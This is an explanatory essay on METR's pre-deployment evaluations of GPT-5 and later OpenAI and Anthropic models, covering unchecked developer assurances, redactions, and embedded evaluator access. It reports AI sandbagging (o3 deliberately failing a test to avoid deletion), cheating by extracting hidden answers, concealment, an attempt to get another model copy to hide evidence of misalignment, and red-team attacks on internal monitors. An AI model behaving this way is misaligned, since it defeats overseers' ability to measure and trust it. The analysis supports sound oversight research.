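METR had OpenAI's written answers to a checklist of questions about how the company had trained GPT-5 and what its staff knew. METR accepted these answers without checking them, and part of its case against sandbagging depends on them.

### What OpenAI told METR

METR made three assumptions that it considered important for judging the risk: that training had not given the model a reason to mislead evaluators, that the model was not much better at sandbagging and sabotage than existing models, and that OpenAI's researchers had seen nothing inconsistent with METR's results. In the system card, OpenAI gives two assertions in support of each assumption, as summarized examples rather than the full text of its answers.

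| What OpenAI told METR | What this rules out, if true | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | A model that looks weak because training taught it to fail, and that a thief could retrain to full strength | Train a copy briefly on good solutions and see whether its scores jump |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Reasoning that looks clean because training penalised anything suspicious | Inspect the grading code and the training logs |
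| The measured abilities fit the trend in effective training compute | A sudden jump in ability that METR's tests failed to show | Recalculate the prediction from the compute figures and earlier models' scores |
| There is no particular reason to think the traces are harder to monitor than METR would assume | A known change in design or training that makes the traces less informative | Measure how often a monitor can recover known facts from the traces |
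| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results | Internal tests or staff experience that show a much stronger model | Read internal test results and incident reports, and interview staff |
| OpenAI knows of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improves performance | METR testing the model with much worse tools than OpenAI's staff have | Run METR's tasks with OpenAI's internal tools |

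OpenAI did restrict GPT-5 in another field, which shows why METR needed to ask about suppressed abilities. It trained gpt-5-thinking to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and the model refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biological tasks. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 on one of those tasks, against 1.000 for o3's helpful-only version, so an evaluator with only the standard model would have learned almost nothing about what GPT-5 could do there. Refusals are easy to notice, but if a developer trained a model to give wrong answers on AI research tasks, the transcripts might look as if the model simply lacked the ability.

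OpenAI's assurance about training pressure covers only direct pressure on the model's reasoning. A grader that penalised the model for writing "I'll fake this result" in its reasoning would apply direct pressure, and the model might learn to omit the sentence but still fake results. OpenAI says it did not do this, but it did grade the model's answers. For instance, it gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Such training should make the model more honest, but it might also teach it to appear honest, and that habit could spread from its answers to its reasoning. An outsider could check for this by measuring, at several points in training, how often the model cheats and how often its reasoning mentions cheating. If the cheating stayed constant while the mentions became rarer, the reasoning traces would have become less reliable without any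 direct pressure.

The assurance about the trend also leaves some room for interpretation. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so a technique that halves the computing power needed for a given result doubles the effective compute. A developer that isn't sure whether its methods have become two or four times as efficient can call a wide range of scores "on trend".

The last three assurances in the table concern what OpenAI knows or has reason to expect. All three could still be true if gpt-5-thinking had sandbagged in OpenAI's own tests as well as in METR's. They protect METR if OpenAI withholds what it knows, but not if the model has misled OpenAI.

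METR could partly test the assurance about tools when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI had said during the GPT-5 evaluation that it knew of no tools or techniques that drastically improve performance, but for Codex-Max it said it had shared any that it knew of. METR tried OpenAI's Codex agent software and a simple program that automatically condenses the agent's history. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own software, and the estimated time horizon with Codex was under an hour. METR also allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. These checks make it less likely that METR had simply set the model up badly, but they can't rule out a better tool that METR doesn't know about.

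### Why unchecked answers raised METR's confidence

OpenAI reports that the background information gave METR much higher confidence in its conclusions than it had reached in previous pre-deployment evaluations. Without OpenAI's answers, METR would have had to guess whether the company had penalised suspicious reasoning during training or had an internal tool that doubled the model's time horizon, because ordinary testing could not have settled either question. METR still had to take the written answers on trust, but it would be wrong only if somebody at OpenAI had lied, had not known the truth, or had chosen words that were true but misleading. Specific questions also give staff a reason to find out what they don't know.

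How much confidence this justifies depends on who answered and what they looked at, and OpenAI's card includes neither detail. In the Codex-Max report, which used a similar table, METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true for the assessment. That is sensible as long as readers treat METR's conclusions as conditional on OpenAI's answers.

### Gaps in the evidence

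OpenAI says METR received all the key background information it asked for, so a gap in the evaluation does not show that OpenAI refused to provide something.

METR could read gpt-5-thinking's reasoning in only some of its assessments, and OpenAI doesn't identify which. In the others, METR could see that an attempt had failed but not whether the model had failed on purpose. The model could therefore have sandbagged in those runs, even without knowing which they were, if it habitually held back on one type of task.

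According to the Codex-Max report, METR ran GPT-5 on the same role-plays about murder, blackmail and leaking information that it used for Codex-Max. GPT-5 never took the harmful action, but METR had no access to its reasoning in those runs, so the model may have considered the harmful option and rejected it, never thought of it, or recognised the scenario as a test.

METR's tests also included no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so the model could have done its best on most tasks and deliberately failed those where success would be bad for it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test, given to GPT-5's predecessor o3, that contained a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score. Even without such a note, a model can underperform because of its own assumptions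 about what a high score will lead to, and METR had no procedure that would reliably have exposed this.

The model might also have an ability that prompting alone doesn't bring out. An evaluator can look for one through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task. Suppose gpt-5-thinking solves about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and an evaluator trains a copy on a few dozen correct solutions to similar tasks. The copy should improve a little through ordinary learning. If its success rate jumped to two thirds, it would be much more likely that the model already had the ability. An evaluator can only run this test if the developer lets it train the model.

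OpenAI's account of METR's work doesn't mention access to the model's internal activity either, so the model may have recognised many more of METR's tests than it wrote about. O'Brien recommends standards for giving evaluators secure access to internal activity, information about training data, deployment settings and the developer's own test results. With access to internal activity, evaluators might be able to neutralise a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. O'Brien also argues that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

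OpenAI also gives no date for the version METR tested, though it dates the versions SecureBio used (13 July for gpt-5-thinking and 26 July for the helpful-only model). OpenAI could have changed the model between METR's tests and the release, but nothing published suggests an important difference.

METR got access too late to prevent harm from internal use or theft of the model. Its tests also couldn't show what the model had already done inside OpenAI or whether anyone had stolen it. To find out, METR would require the company's usage logs and security records. METR recommends assessing these risks before or during training.

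### Redactions and the right to block publication

METR removed some material from its public report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong:

- further details and the specific wording of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from reasoning traces
- some context about an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release

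Sato said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

The exact wording of the checklist is probably the most important thing readers are missing, because so much depends on words like "direct" and "known". OpenAI might have told METR that it never graded reasoning traces, or that it graded them for readability but not for signs of misalignment. Either answer would fit the summary in the card, but the first would be much more reassuring. Longer extracts from the traces could help readers judge whether a remark about a test led the model to work differently.

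METR set out its terms with OpenAI in the Codex-Max report. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. They informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information, not approve conclusions about safety. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

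METR still defends the arrangement. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that developers can reasonably check a report for accidental disclosures. METR called the pilot "an excellent step forward" and supports trying out this kind of evaluation without the added difficulty of a formal oversight relationship.

That seems a fair defence of the reassuring conclusions METR published, since they were METR's own views. The right to block matters more for warnings, because OpenAI could have stopped METR from telling the public about anything alarming in OpenAI's confidential answers. An alarming test result would have been harder to suppress, because METR was free to publish anything that depended only on access the public now had, and could have repeated the test after the release. So when an evaluator working under these terms issues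 no warning, that is better evidence about what its tests showed than about what the developer told it in confidence.

### The Codex-Max timetable

METR published a day-by-day account of its access to Codex-Max in November 2025, which shows how hurried such an evaluation can be.

- **4 November:** METR received an early version of the model.
- **5 November:** It got access to that version's reasoning and sent OpenAI the assurance checklist.
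- **7 November:** It received a second version, also with visible reasoning.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most critical parts of the checklist.
- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR to treat the second version as final.
- **12 November:** OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that version, and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.
- **14 November:** METR gave OpenAI a preliminary report to review.

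METR collected its main results after OpenAI told it about the bug, which left about two days before it shared the preliminary report. The bug also shows that a developer can give an evaluator wrong information in good faith. On 11 November, OpenAI presumably believed that METR had a sound final version to test. OpenAI found the possible problem a day later and told METR, which might never have noticed it on its own.

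METR's access to the reasoning did not include zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no copy of what an evaluator sends. METR doesn't say whether this limited its tests. It could matter to any evaluator with private tasks, because tasks that leak into training data become much less useful. METR hadn't managed to read the reasoning across all its main evaluations of Codex-Max, but hoped to do so in future.

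### GPT-5.6 Sol and visible misbehaviour

OpenAI gave METR more material for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had the final model with its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably without some of the usual safeguards. It also had a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software, updated answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents inside the company.

But METR learned less from its own capability tests than it had with GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to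 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had used OpenAI's information to support its own measurements of GPT-5, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it used such information partly in place of its own measurements.

METR also saw that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was partly reassured that this behaviour was fairly easy to see. OpenAI avoided training against the model's reasoning, extensively monitored the model's use inside the company, and told METR about the incidents it found. METR argued that a company able to catch this misbehaviour would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

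This is decent evidence that OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that it catches careful misbehaviour, because OpenAI could only report the incidents it caught. Those incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and nobody can know how many similar attempts went unnoticed. METR said it might become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. It says traditional pre-deployment evaluations cannot rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

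Outsiders have since had some access of that kind. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same with part of Anthropic's monitoring earlier in the year, with similar results. These findings don't show that any model has exploited the vulnerabilities, but they make it harder to assume that a company would have caught anything serious.

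### Reviewing a developer's own argument

After the 2025 pilot, Anthropic continued to let METR criticise its written safety arguments. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's alignment assessment, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR recommended investigating evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

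METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. In another review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. METR also suggested a larger sample and more detailed answer options for Anthropic's staff surveys about using the model.

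METR had to reach its conclusion about GPT-5 before release, so it could not draw on weeks of public use. Pre-deployment evaluators need either tests that can show a model's limits or good information from the developer, and METR's tests were becoming less able to show those limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. A small amount of information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly on trend. For Claude Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge about trends and on information from Anthropic, and used its own tests only as a supplement. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

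METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was narrower than its evaluation of GPT-5. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days, used five tasks to test capabilities, and focused on whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

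The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, by the company's internal measures, AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this determination. That may well be accurate, but a reader could easily think that outside testers had checked the threshold, which METR said it had not attempted.

### Evaluators inside the companies

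In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the following month that METR's researchers had received it. The difference this access makes is already visible in METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2. METR wrote its pre-deployment observations on 23 September, using API access and some information from Anthropic. By the time Anthropic released the model in November, METR was pointing readers to a newer assessment of AI research at the company, which drew on much more internal information.

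OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Evaluators disagree about what they should do with such access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publish the results. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR, answers in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that companies' claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate the important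 questions themselves and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 give some support to both positions. An outsider with the training records could check whether OpenAI had graded the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. It is much less clear what would falsify the assurance that no known evidence "directly" contradicts METR's "core" results. Cotra's approach would be more useful for checking that assurance, because an evaluator could look through the internal results and describe what they show.

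METR now proposes three investigations at each developer. The first, on alignment, would examine internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second, on control, would assess whether the company's internal agents could get away with serious harm. The third would measure how much AI is accelerating the company's progress. For GPT-5, the published evidence on whether training had suppressed signs of misalignment was OpenAI's one-sentence assurance about direct pressure.

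Deeper access would not make METR independent of the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority there that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is hard to dispute while access is voluntary, and it also applied to OpenAI and GPT-5. An evaluator without authority can still publish what it finds, but it can't insist on seeing more.

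Developers also have a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share, because the more training records and unreleased models an evaluator can reach, the more an attacker could gain by breaking into it. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.
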